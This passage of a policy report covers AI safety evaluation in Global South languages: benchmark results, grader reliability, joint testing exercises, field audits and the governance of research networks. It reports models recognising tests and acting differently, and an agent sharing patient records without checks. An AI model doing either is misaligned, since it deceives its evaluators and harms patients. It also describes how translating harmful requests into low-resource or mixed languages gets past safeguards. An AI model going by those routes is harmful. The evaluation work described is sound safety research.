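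The weakest part is the use of Grok in steps 2 and 3. Native speakers can reject an implausible situation, but their review doesn't add local dangers that Grok left out. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote and native speakers of seven languages then adapted to local places and institutions, but these prompts also began in English. *LSR* uses harmful requests written directly in the local languages. Writing them this way is slower but more likely to capture how people really ask.

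Local knowledge also helps teams choose which harms to test for. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) covers attempts to get a model to help with fraud involving Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and UPI, its instant-payment system.

A small team can most easily fool itself when grading a model's answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the International Network's second joint exercise, which included 400 Japanese answers from one model. Human graders found 30 of them unacceptable, while the automated grader found only 11, all among those 30. The two agreed on 381 of the 400 answers, or 95%, even though the automated grader missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable ones.

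A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Both graders accepted nearly everything, so chance alone would produce about 90% agreement here. Kappa is therefore about 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A team should report both kappa and the share of harmful answers that its grader missed.

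Human checks are feasible if the team samples carefully. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each language grade 250 answers each. At two minutes an answer, that is 25 hours of work per language. They found that the automated grader's scores matched human grades less often in languages with less training data and in less widely supported scripts.

### What the tests have found

Akinode and colleagues sorted answers to harmful prompts into three groups: harmful help, refusals, and off-target answers, which usually meant the model had not understood the prompt. The table shows some of their results as percentages, with the seven African languages averaged.

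| Model | Harmful help, English | Harmful help, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 9 | 91 | 83 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 2 | 76 | 54 | 44 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18 | 12 | 79 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 33 | 81 | 43 | 24 |

All four models refused less often in African languages, but only two gave harmful help more often. When Gemini failed to refuse a request it would have refused in English, it nearly always gave an off-target answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most worrying result because it apparently understood enough to help with many requests it would have refused in English. It is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and all four companies have since released stronger ones, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current systems.

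Refusal rates alone can be a misleading measure of safety. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt. According to *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), another model "refused" all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. Poor comprehension seems to explain much of both results. The Hausa model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless requests. Every test therefore needs harmless prompts and a separate label for answers that make no sense.

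A model that understands Hausa poorly is less able to give harmful help in it, but this protection is temporary. A later model that understands Hausa well will be able to give such help unless its safety training has improved just as much.

Guardrails also did poorly. Nearly half of those Azime and colleagues tested scored 53% or less on F1, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms. About half the prompts were harmful, so guessing would have scored around 50%. The team then trained its own guardrails, which performed about as well as models up to 30 times their size. A clinic or phone company could run such a small model cheaply.

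Many people in Lagos and Mumbai mix English with another language in the same sentence. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in which harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and 69% in mixed text, with rates above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. But comparing mixed text only with English can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of the other language.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared factual accuracy in English, Hindi and a mix of the two. Llama 3.1 answered 86% of questions accurately in English but only 24% in Hindi, and mixing Hindi with English made almost no further difference. Language may affect refusals differently, so a safety test should include all three versions.

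Other studies of mixed text found smaller effects. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's average accuracy fell from 69% in English to 61% when instructions were three-quarters mixed, with the Indian languages in Roman letters. However, most models scored below 50% at recognising toxic text in this form. For *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures. About 2% of their prompts got past a safety filter in mixed language but not in English. The 2% is not comparable with the 69%, because it counts all prompts, including many the filter would have allowed in any language.

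### The Network's joint exercises

The International Network has run three joint exercises. UK AISI dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025, and the Network published results from the third in July 2025. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part in the second and third. Neither report lists the United States as a participant.

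The second exercise covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests centrally, and each institute graded the responses in one to three languages. As in CGIAR's seed trials, the partners needed local expertise more than their own equipment.

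Human graders accepted an average of 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. The Kenyan team found refusals that still contained partial instructions, and a model that revealed a secret word while refusing to do so. The automated grader did not recognise an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

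Automated graders disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The rate for Kiswahili was no higher than 5%, but this doesn't prove that the grader handled the language well. The Japanese institute reported that human graders could see the automated verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents, meaning models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. This time the organisers kept the automated verdicts off the main grading sheet. The two automated graders disagreed with people on 38% and 42% of the Kiswahili tasks. An agent's actions are harder to judge than a single answer, so hiding the verdicts probably explains only part of the increase in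 disagreement. In most languages the automated graders were more lenient than people.

The Kenyan team wrote ten new fraud tasks for this exercise, with simulated tools, covering subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and analysed the Kiswahili results. The larger, closed model passed 50.6% of the 156 tasks, and the smaller, open one passed 19.9%. A failure did not always mean harm, since an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task. But the Kenyan graders found a serious problem even in the better model, which compiled and shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

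Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity. Only three members ran its evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya's fraud tasks and language analysis were in the other strand.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's first guidance for outside evaluators, tells them to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. It does not cover how to build new evaluations or test refusals, which a team designing a Swahili test would most need to know. The Network may cover these in later guidance.

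### Audits of systems already in use

Field audits study how a working system affects the people it scores or advises. They need records and cooperation more than computing power. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe Eticas' audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. The auditors examined 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were correct for 68% of men but only 39% of women, and it was also more likely to miss deterioration in the women. The auditors recommended that hospitals warn their staff about these differences.

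Their audit of the child-welfare model shows how a high score can mislead a ministry. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it ranked children by their risk of entering a programme that separates them from their families. About three children in 1,000 enter that programme. The model flagged the 5% of children it ranked as highest risk and still missed about a quarter of those whom the authorities separated. For every 1,000 children, caseworkers would receive a list of 50, of whom about two would enter the programme. Some of the other 48 might also need help, but a caseworker who heard only that the model was "94% accurate" would trust it far too much.

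Eticas assessed a language-model service that advises farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The developers had checked its answers to selected questions, but had no structured defence against hidden instructions in the material the service reads and no plan for handling AI incidents. This was one of 13 short assessments, mostly of systems at an early stage, when faults are cheaper to fix.

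Local teams have done similar work without a developer's cooperation. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires used the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in Salta to reconstruct how it worked, and found that its training data was contaminated. In the city of Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups brought a court case against a face-recognition system for finding fugitives. Court-ordered examinations revealed searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the case ended with a ruling that the system was unconstitutional. Legal expertise may therefore give a network access that more computers would not.

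Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that safety institutes will not fill this gap, because their mandates cover frontier models and omit systems already in use. Their main criticism holds, since no institute has a duty to inspect a ministry's welfare software, but it is somewhat overstated. AISI reports that Singapore's institute published advice in 2026 on testing whole AI systems rather than models alone. The joint exercises also dealt with fraud and privacy, although they used simulated tools.

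The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes a review of AI after deployment, led by researchers from those countries. The safety report that the Global South Network is preparing could partly serve this purpose. But a review can only summarise existing audits, and there are still very few.

### Computing costs and company terms

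Even a modest test becomes expensive when a team repeats it on many models. To save money, Azime and colleagues tried only one version of their instructions on the paid, closed models, compared with five on most others. The results for the closed models therefore depend more on the wording used. They also retrained models on powerful data-centre chips, which many African universities would have to rent.

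Companies can change or withdraw a model at any time. Akinode and colleagues lost access to Grok 3 and Grok 4 during their study because the provider retired them. Safety filters in closed models also often blocked the translation of harmful prompts into Yoruba, so the team used a small open model that other researchers had adapted to African languages.

Governments can also interrupt access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A 19-day interruption would inconvenience a year-long study, but it could ruin a test that a health ministry needed before signing a contract. A network can negotiate notice periods with a company, but those would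 not bind the company's government.

Subsidised access also creates dependence on the company that provides it. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes free model use for health and education programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money but worry that many services will rely on one company's model and its own tests. An independent test set that works on any model would reduce this risk.

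Strong open-weight models ease several of these problems. The best are now only months behind the leading closed models. Nobody can take back a copy that a team has downloaded, so researchers can rerun an old test on exactly the same model, which is often impossible with a closed one. But the largest open models need more computing power than most universities have, so teams often rent access to them from an American company. Testing an open model also can't show whether a closed one, such as ChatGPT, gives safe advice in Hausa.

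An outside team may never see the exact system in use if the operator controls which version people receive. For such cases, AI4GS's *AI for the Global South* recommends "shadow evaluations", in which auditors work from partial data and state their assumptions. This is a reasonable compromise if the auditors also repeat the test after major updates.

AI research agents could help most with the shortage of engineers. An agent can already write the software for a test, run it on 20 models and look for bugs, work that might otherwise take a small team weeks. Agents are less reliable at deciding what a result means. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had studied the questions rejected both results. Most of the best agents run on closed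 models, so a team that relies on them becomes more dependent on the companies it is testing. Paying native speakers would be a good use of the money a team saves on programming.

### A specialism or a dead end?

Local evaluation could become a respected specialty, but it could also leave regional teams translating prompts while people elsewhere study catastrophic risks. The joint exercises give some reason to worry about this, since Singapore designed the multilingual test and Britain led the work on cyberattacks, while Kenya mostly translated and graded. A researcher who did only that for five years would know a lot about Swahili answers but might never have designed a test of a dangerous capability.

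Gaps in the languages that safeguards cover can add to catastrophic risk. Akinode and colleagues cite earlier research in which harmful prompts in Zulu got past GPT-4's safeguards. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse questions about making a pathogen but tests the refusals only in English. An attacker who speaks no Zulu could still use free software to translate the question into Zulu and the answer back into English. Any institute that tests an unreleased model for such dangers therefore needs good prompts in many languages and people who can judge the answers. A regional team could offer both in return for privileged access.

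Language skills alone won't protect regional teams' specialism, because speakers also live elsewhere. The Network tested Telugu and Hindi without India as a member, and the lead researchers on *AfriGuard* and *TukaBench* work at universities in Germany and Canada. Knowledge of local laws and institutions is harder to replace. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer tested misuse under Canadian law. A Nairobi team that knows how mobile-money fraud works and which clinic records a hospital may share has a stronger advantage than one that only knows Swahili.

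This knowledge is also relevant to a central problem in frontier testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. In the third joint exercise, agents working in English sometimes wrote that they were in a simulation, partly because the tools looked artificial. A researcher who makes a fake Kenyan payment service so convincing that an agent treats it as real is learning a skill she can also use in tests of cyberattacks or sabotage. She could then study how an open-weight model recognises tests, which does not require a developer's permission.

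Whether an evaluator gets to design tests depends largely on how her network divides the work. Grading contracts bring in steady money, so a network may be tempted to accept nothing else. It could instead set aside a day a week for its evaluators to design their own tests, and join joint exercises only if it has a share in designing them. Kenya's ten fraud tasks, which other members translated and then graded the results of in their own languages, are a small precedent.

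## Who sets the research agenda

An evaluator in Nairobi can design her own tests only if the people who control her network's money and work plan agree. In a network that depends on donors, those people may not be its board members. CGIAR has reorganised its governance several times since 2009, and its experience helps explain who controls such networks.

### How donors control a network

Members of a governing board vote on strategy and budget, but they can direct only the money that donors have not already assigned. If donors restrict 85% of a network's income, roughly as CGIAR's donors do, even a perfectly representative board can freely allocate only about 15%.

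A large donor can also influence one centre without having a vote there. Candelaria (2024) reports in *The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) as an International Agricultural Research Center* that India and the Gates Foundation each gave IRRI between $11 million and $12 million in 2018. By 2022 India was giving $6.1 million and the foundation $13.4 million, about eight times as much as the Philippines, the host country. Candelaria argues that CGIAR's attempt to centralise, which began in 2019, widened the foundation's influence. These figures support that only weakly, because the foundation's direct grants were higher in 2019 than in any of the next three years. However, some of its money may also reach IRRI through CGIAR's pooled fund.

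Expert reviewers also influence the agenda, though less visibly. A panel of machine-learning researchers would probably rank a study of deception in models above an audit of welfare software, and a panel of lawyers might do the reverse. The choice of director matters even more day to day, because the director hires the staff and decides which donors to respond to.

Control also depends on who owns the results. CGIAR treats its research as a global public good and shares its seed collections under an international treaty. AI safety has no such treaty, even though a Hausa data set has commercial value and a register of harms may contain women's testimony. Researchers at the University of Pretoria helped write the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence for African language data. It gives users in developing countries easier terms and asks others to share the benefits. A network should agree on such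 terms before it collects data.

### CGIAR's reforms

| Period | Main governing bodies | How developing countries took part |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–2009 | An informal group of donors, and a separate board for each centre | Regional representatives chosen through the UN's food agency, and host governments on centre boards |
| 2010–2016 | A Fund Council and a consortium of the centres | Eight of 22 Fund Council seats, shared with regional organisations |
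| From 2016 | A System Council and a management board | Five of 20 regular Council seats |
| From 2020 | The Council, and a small group of people who sat on every participating centre's board | Five Council seats, and host governments in the remaining third of centre board seats |
| From June 2026 | The Council, and a Board on which the centres have a majority | Five of 24 Council votes |

In the early decades each centre ran its own affairs, and donors supported the ones they liked. This protected scientists from central planners, but the centres competed for the same grants and sometimes duplicated each other's work. One host-country official later recalled that a director general used to be "an emperor with their own kingdom". The reforms of 2010 and 2016 added central bodies but left the centres legally independent.

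In 2018 the Council asked a group of funders and centre representatives for bolder ideas. The result was One CGIAR, a plan the Council approved in November 2019. Its supporters argued that climate, water and food problems cut across the centres' specialities. Under the version in CGIAR (2020), the same eight to ten people would hold two-thirds of the votes on every centre's board. The original proposal would later have given them all the votes, but centres objected that this would break their agreements with host governments.

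IPES-Food, an international panel of experts on food systems, criticised the plan in an open letter, published by Global Issues as *‘One CGIAR’ with Two Tiers of Influence* (2020). The panel wrote that the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and the American and British governments were pushing a merger in a "coercive manner" and promising more money if it went through. Michael Fakhri, the UN's special rapporteur on the right to food, called the process a threat to countries' right to set their own research agendas, as quoted in Down To Earth's *Largest public collection of unique plant germplasm in the world*. CGIAR replied that the reform would not alter its seed collections. Some scientists who had worked with the centres for decades, including Raj Paroda, a former head of India's agricultural research council, also wrote a letter of concern, which appears with CGIAR's response in the CGIAR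 High-level Advisory Panel's *Final HLAP Report to CGIAR System Board* (2023).

The full legal merger that IPES-Food feared did not happen. In February 2023 the boards of 12 centres approved a partnership agreement that kept them as separate organisations and called for an independent review that year. Two forestry centres stayed out. The critics' complaint about the process has more support. Morrow Sodali, the consultancy that carried out the review, surveyed 145 people and interviewed 64. Its *CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023) reports a strong perception that Northern funders had imposed the reform. A third of respondents thought the new arrangement was fit for purpose, and 57% thought it was not.

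Much of the failure was practical. Seven people had to sit on 12 centre boards as well as the central one. One of them had a contract for 30 days a year and worked about 120. Centre boards that used to meet for two or three days now met for two or three hours, twice a year, and some could not make decisions because too few members came. The shared members rarely used their majority, so it did little to unite the centres, which still resented it. Pooled funding also grew more slowly than the reformers expected. They had wanted it to make up at least half of CGIAR's funding by 2022.

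Host governments felt that nobody had listened to them. They provide land, tax exemptions and the legal status that lets a centre operate, but CGIAR did not count these as contributions as it did cash. One Council member calculated that a single host's support was worth more than many of the big funders gave. A director general warned that a minister could end the arrangement with one signature.

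The audit and finance committee shared by all the centres did work, and statements about it received five of the ten highest scores in the survey. It offered a service that most centres could not provide as well themselves, whereas the shared board members mainly took away votes. But the committee's own members were overworked and rated audit oversight across the system poorly.

The CGIAR Board that took office on 15 June 2026 gives the centres the same two-thirds majority that the shared members once held over them. It seats the chairs of 12 centre boards and six independent members. The Board also chooses its own independent members, which the Council used to do. Hailemariam Dessalegn, a former prime minister of Ethiopia, became its chair in August (CGIAR, 2026). The other four independent members named so far come from Brazil, India and southern Africa.

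Giving the centres control still doesn't give it to the countries they serve. The centre chairs include Pascal Lamy, the French former head of the World Trade Organization, and Henk Ovink, a former Dutch water envoy. The chairs also have legal duties to both their own centre and the whole partnership, which would conflict if, for example, the Board considered closing a weak centre.

The Council, where funders have most of the votes, still approves the division of unrestricted money. Under the CGIAR (2026) framework, it tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and the support of funders who supply two-thirds of the contributions. With all 24 members present, nine can block a proposal. The five developing-country constituencies would be one vote short of blocking it even if India, the African Development Bank and the United Arab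 Emirates, which sit as funders, joined them. A few large donors can block a proposal if together they supply more than a third of the contributions.

### The African Academy of Sciences

African scientists founded the African Academy of Sciences, based in Nairobi, in 1985. In 2015 the academy and the African Union's development agency set up a platform to manage research grants. The Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and the British government supported the platform, and Wellcome handed over DELTAS Africa, a programme of about $100 million that trained researchers at African institutions. The aim was to move decisions about African science from London and Seattle to Africa.

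In 2021 the main funders withdrew, citing problems with the academy's governance but making few details public. Their programmes, including DELTAS Africa, moved to the Science for Africa Foundation, a new organisation in Nairobi led by Tom Kariuki, who had directed the academy's grant programmes. The academy lost most of the work that had made it an important funder.

One reading is that the funders enforced accountability. They were responsible for large sums of public and charitable money, and hundreds of researchers depended on an institution in trouble. The funders protected those researchers by moving the programmes to another African organisation with experienced staff, and they kept the management in Nairobi. If the programmes had stayed where they were, a scandal might have ended them.

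The other reading is that a few foreign institutions overrode African ownership. An academy of elected African scientists had taken decades to build, and these institutions could remove most of its influence in a few months. The leaders of its successor know the same could happen to them, which might make them careful about disagreeing with a donor.

Both readings can be true, though the outcome for researchers supports the first more than the second. But without a public account of the problems, outsiders cannot tell whether they could have been fixed more slowly. A new network could reduce this doubt by agreeing in advance which failures allow donors to suspend payments, who investigates them, and how long the board has to correct them. The investigators should include people from the region who work for neither side. The academy also had less bargaining power than a CGIAR host government,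 because it had no land or legal status to withdraw.

### Conflicts of interest in AI networks

The AI safety networks are too young to have had a comparable crisis, but they already raise similar questions. The African Hub takes its leaders from the two institutions that run it and its money from two foreign governments, so it probably answers to those institutions and governments first, while other African institutions must rely mostly on persuasion to influence it. India's institute has a different problem, because it is supposed to find faults in AI but is run by the IndiaAI Mission, which also promotes the use of AI.

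Company money is harder to trace. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) names Google as the Center's partner on a project to write a white paper on cloud policy and train African data-protection authorities, which may one day have to investigate Google. The Center also worked with Google on a fully funded course about the economics of AI, and with Meta on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. The Center deserves credit for naming these partners, but readers would also need to know the amount of each payment and the conditions attached to judge its independence.

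Several members of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI have similar ties to technology companies. Google gave $1 million to help set up the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, and Google and OpenAI were among the founding backers of ROOST, which builds online safety tools. Cognizant is itself a member. At the network's launch, Microsoft's responsible AI chief was on the panel and, according to Digital Watch, the company promised infrastructure investment and data.

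Companies know how people use their products, and an evaluator who never speaks to them will make avoidable mistakes. At the same summit, developers of frontier models promised to share usage data and support tests in more languages. Abhishek Singh, who leads the IndiaAI Mission, hopes the network will help ensure they do. But a network cannot credibly check companies' promises if those companies help choose the tests.

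There is no evidence that a gift has changed any of these organisations' findings. The greater risk is that a team never proposes a study that would embarrass its sponsor, and nobody outside notices. A reasonable rule would let companies supply data and correct factual errors, but give them no vote on what the network tests or publishes. Researchers whose salaries come from a company should not evaluate its models. The network could disclose each year all funding above a small amount, including free computing and model access, which can be worth more than cash.

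### What counts as safety

Donors also influence what people mean by safety. Britain's AI Security Institute funds AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, to study evaluation methods, and the group ran its fellowship on how AI systems cooperate. Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's IDRC fund the African Hub, also in Cape Town, which is cataloguing harms to women and girls. Canada adopted a feminist aid policy in 2017. The British government pays for both approaches, through departments with different jobs.

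This doesn't prove that the donors chose the topics. Researchers look for funders who share their interests, and Rachel Adams, who co-leads the Hub, had written about AI and global inequality before it opened. But funding may still influence what young researchers in Cape Town study, since those who need a salary will notice which subjects offer paid work.

People who want to concentrate on catastrophic risk argue that a pandemic started with the help of AI, or an AI system that escapes human control, would harm Africans as much as anyone. Very few people work on these dangers, and some of the damage could be permanent. Supporters of this focus also worry that a very broad definition of safety lets a donor claim to support it while paying for general work on digital policy.

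Those who prefer a broad definition of AI safety start from harms that are already happening. At the network's launch, Kenya's Philip Thigo included environmental damage and wanted accountability at every stage, from the mines that supply materials for the hardware to the finished model. A narrow definition can also miss harms to workers, such as the Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could make its models safer. Chenai Chair of Masakhane suggested that a farming tool with a male voice could lead to violence against women who use it. Researchers at a California laboratory would be unlikely to think of this conjecture, which a field study could test.

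The disagreement depends largely on how likely people think a catastrophe is in the next decade or so, and how much they think a regional team could do to prevent one. Someone who thinks the risk is high may still want a team in Lagos to audit hospital software if the team has no access to unreleased models, while someone who thinks the risk is low might support work on dangerous capabilities because it builds technical skill. Tests of whether safeguards work in African languages appeal to both camps, but a study of data workers' pay does little to prevent a pandemic, so a network eventually has to choose which work to prioritize.

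It is hard to ask the public which AI risks matter most. The Global Center on AI Governance added questions to a national survey of 3,095 South Africans and found that about two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what AI means, so they could hardly rank its risks in the abstract. Researchers would learn more by asking people whether a computer system had wrongly refused them a grant, or whether somebody had made a fake picture of them.

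A network can start work before settling the definition of AI safety. It could publish how much it spends on research into each kind of harm, and let its members allocate the funds that donors have not restricted. Donors would still favour their own subjects, but the published figures would show by how much.

### Three ways to organise a network

| Form | Speed | Fairness | Cost of coordination |
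|---|---|---|---|
| One central institute | High, because one director can decide | Low for distant countries unless they help appoint the director | Low |
| A hub with branches | High for shared services, lower for joint priorities | Good if the branches choose most of the board | Moderate |
| A federation of equals | Low, especially if everyone must agree | High on paper, though larger members have more staff for meetings | High |

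A federation becomes harder to coordinate as it grows. The Global South Network has 15 members, which makes 105 possible pairs, but only 14 links are necessary if one member acts as the hub. Requiring consensus adds delay. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of approving a proposal within a month. All 15 will approve it in time only about one time in five, whereas a two-thirds majority will almost always do so. Centralisation does not guarantee speed either. A senior manager at One CGIAR complained that a decision there involved more than 70 people.

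If a network decides everything by majority vote, a small member can lose every time. The network could instead let each branch decide what to test in its own country and use majority votes only for shared spending. It could also reserve some money for proposals from the smallest members, which have the least time to write applications.

For AI safety, a hub with branches seems the best of the three. The example of CGIAR's audit committee suggests that members accept a central body more readily when it does something useful for them, such as renting computing power, auditing accounts or negotiating with developers. The branches should elect most of the board, with a minority of seats for donors and none for companies. This is harder when the hub's host university employs the staff and holds the grants, so the agreement with the university should state that the board appoints the director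 and can move the network elsewhere.

If a developer offers two weeks' access to an unreleased model, a federation that needs 15 signatures to accept will probably miss the chance. The branches could give the director standing permission to accept such offers on terms they have already approved, including the right to publish. They would also choose the tests in advance and keep a list ready in each language, so the director would decide only whether to accept the offer.

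## How regional research reaches standards and company practice

A safety test changes little until somebody acts on the result, such as a developer fixing the model, a ministry refusing to buy it, or a standards committee asking every developer to run the same test. Researchers from the Global South have occasionally changed a company's tests or a government's contract terms. More often, they have taken part in a process without visibly changing its outcome.

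A network is present when its researchers hold a seat or appear on an attendance list. It contributes when they submit text, data or comments. It has an effect when a rule, a test or a purchase changes because of what they submitted. Organisers usually report presence because it is the easiest to count. Effect is harder to establish, and the best way to do so is to compare the text before and after the researchers commented.

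### From a finding to a rule

Suppose a team in Kano, Nigeria, finds that automated graders miss harmful medical advice in Hausa, much as the joint exercises found that graders misjudged answers in Kiswahili. The team wants an international standard to require human checks. ISO and IEC, which publish voluntary technical standards for everything from screws to software, run a joint committee on AI. The team's idea would go through roughly these steps:

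1. The team persuades Nigeria's standards body to support the idea. ISO has one member per country, and companies and individuals cannot join.
2. The standards body proposes a project to the committee. Two-thirds of the members voting have to agree, and at least five have to supply experts.
3. A working group writes a draft under a project editor.
4. Countries send written comments, often with replacement wording, and the working group decides which to accept.
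5. Countries vote on the final text. A full standard needs the support of two-thirds of the voting members, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it.
6. Countries decide whether to adopt the text. In Rwanda a national standard goes through a technical committee and a public review before approval, according to the Rwanda Standards Board's *NSD Work Programme Jan Jun 25* (2025).
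7. A regulator, a buyer or a company requires the standard in practice.

Most other decisions need only a simple majority under the ISO/IEC directives. A vote against a draft counts only if the country gives technical reasons, so a delegate with test results can object more effectively than one with a general complaint.

The process often takes about three years. Companies will have replaced their models several times by then, so a useful standard describes how to run a test without naming models.

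International standards can affect countries that did not help write them, because World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A Kenyan regulator who wants a different test, for example, may have to justify it to trading partners.

### The ISO and IEC committee on AI

The joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), first met in 2018 and has grown quickly. The earlier figures below come from an archived ISO page and the later ones from the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

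| | December 2020 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 31 | 49 |
| Observing members | 16 | 26 |
| Published standards | 6 | 40 |
| Projects under way | 22 | 61 |

About a third of the members are developing countries. If the same proportion holds among the voting members, these countries have about 16 votes, and 13 would be enough to block a full standard if everyone voted. This is more formal power than developing countries have in CGIAR's council. To use it, they would need people with time to read the drafts and agree on technical objections.

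Not all of the committee's members attend its meetings. When Singapore hosted in April 2026, the organisers expected more than 35 national bodies, about half of the 75 members. A plenary usually draws around 250 people, half of them online. Reports can overstate attendance. When India was the host, Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reported more than 350 experts from 70 countries.

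The committee's parent body, which covers all information technology, publishes lists of the countries at its meetings. Voting members at its May 2025 plenary in Singapore included Nigeria, South Africa, Zimbabwe, Indonesia and Ecuador, while Ethiopia, Libya and Rwanda sent observers (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). A year later in São Paulo, there were 25 voting members, and only Nigeria and South Africa were from Africa (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Peru was the only observer. Brazil, which had missed the Singapore meeting, attended the one at home. Travel distance doesn't fully explain attendance, though, because Ecuador went to Singapore but not to São Paulo.

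Irregular attendance weakens a country's influence because standards take years to draft, and the person who proposed a change needs to be there, at least online, when the working group discusses it. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African digital-policy group CIPESA, lists the lack of money for consistent participation among the continent's main difficulties in global policy meetings.

Leadership is much less balanced than membership. South Africa and China each hold one of the committee's 19 listed leadership posts, while Americans hold four, including chair until the end of 2027. The American standards body also runs the secretariat. Avashlin Moodley of South Africa jointly leads the group on language processing, which is useful for anyone who wants better tests in African languages.

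India's contributions are the easiest to trace. Sankaran (2024) reports in *ISO IEC SC42* that, as an Indian delegate to the April 2024 meetings in Seoul, he discussed text he had submitted for a document on verifying AI systems. The text covered how to evaluate explanations of how AI classifies images, and a British expert leading the group advised him on refining it. At the same meetings, the committee backed an Indian editor, Srinivas Poosarla, for a preliminary project on removing personal details from training data (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). An editor has to follow the group's decisions but drafts the wording that the other members respond to.

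Singapore has gone furthest in turning its own testing work into a draft standard. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), by the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. The proposal builds on software and guidance that Singapore had already developed. In September 2025 the committee's plan still assigned that number to a document on systems that keep learning after release, which the committee did not expect to write for at least five years, so Singapore apparently got its own topic prioritised.

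Singapore's draft could still change a great deal. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* describes it as an approved work item for a technical specification, which is less formal than a full standard. Without Singapore's money and AI safety institute, Kenya or Ghana could not easily develop a similar proposal alone. They could more realistically propose a clause for Singapore's draft, such as one requiring native speakers to check a sample of automated grades in every language tested.

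Evaluators would bring skills the committee has lacked. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) observed that most of the committee's members were general standards organisations without deep technical AI expertise, and that safety institutes had largely not taken part. Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia were already active.

A network can also take part without going through a national body, by becoming a liaison organisation to the committee. Liaison organisations can comment on drafts but not vote. ISO lists 29 of them. About a third are European, including a small legal non-profit that joins individual working groups, and none represents Africa, Asia or Latin America as a region. The ASEAN AI Safety Network could be a good candidate once it has staff.

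African countries join standards committees in large numbers when the subject matters to them and somebody helps to pay. At least 15 were voting members of the ISO committee on toilets that work without sewers, according to ANSI's *Participation ISO/PC 305 Sustainable Non-sewered Sanitation Systems*. The Gates Foundation was funding the technology and supported the committee, and Senegal's standards body shared the secretariat with the American one. Low interest in AI standards is therefore not inevitable, though few donors have such a direct stake in those standards.

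### What the Codex Trust Fund bought

Food standards are the closest precedent for paying poorer countries to take part in setting standards. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to set food standards. These standards became more important in 1995, when the World Trade Organization made them the reference point for disputes over food safety. Many countries affected by the standards could not afford to send anyone to the meetings.

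FAO and WHO launched the Codex Trust Fund in 2003. Over the next 12 years it paid for more than 2,000 trips to Codex meetings and ran some training. The poorest countries received the most support. Others had to pay for some of their own delegates, and support ended after several years, so that governments would take over the cost.

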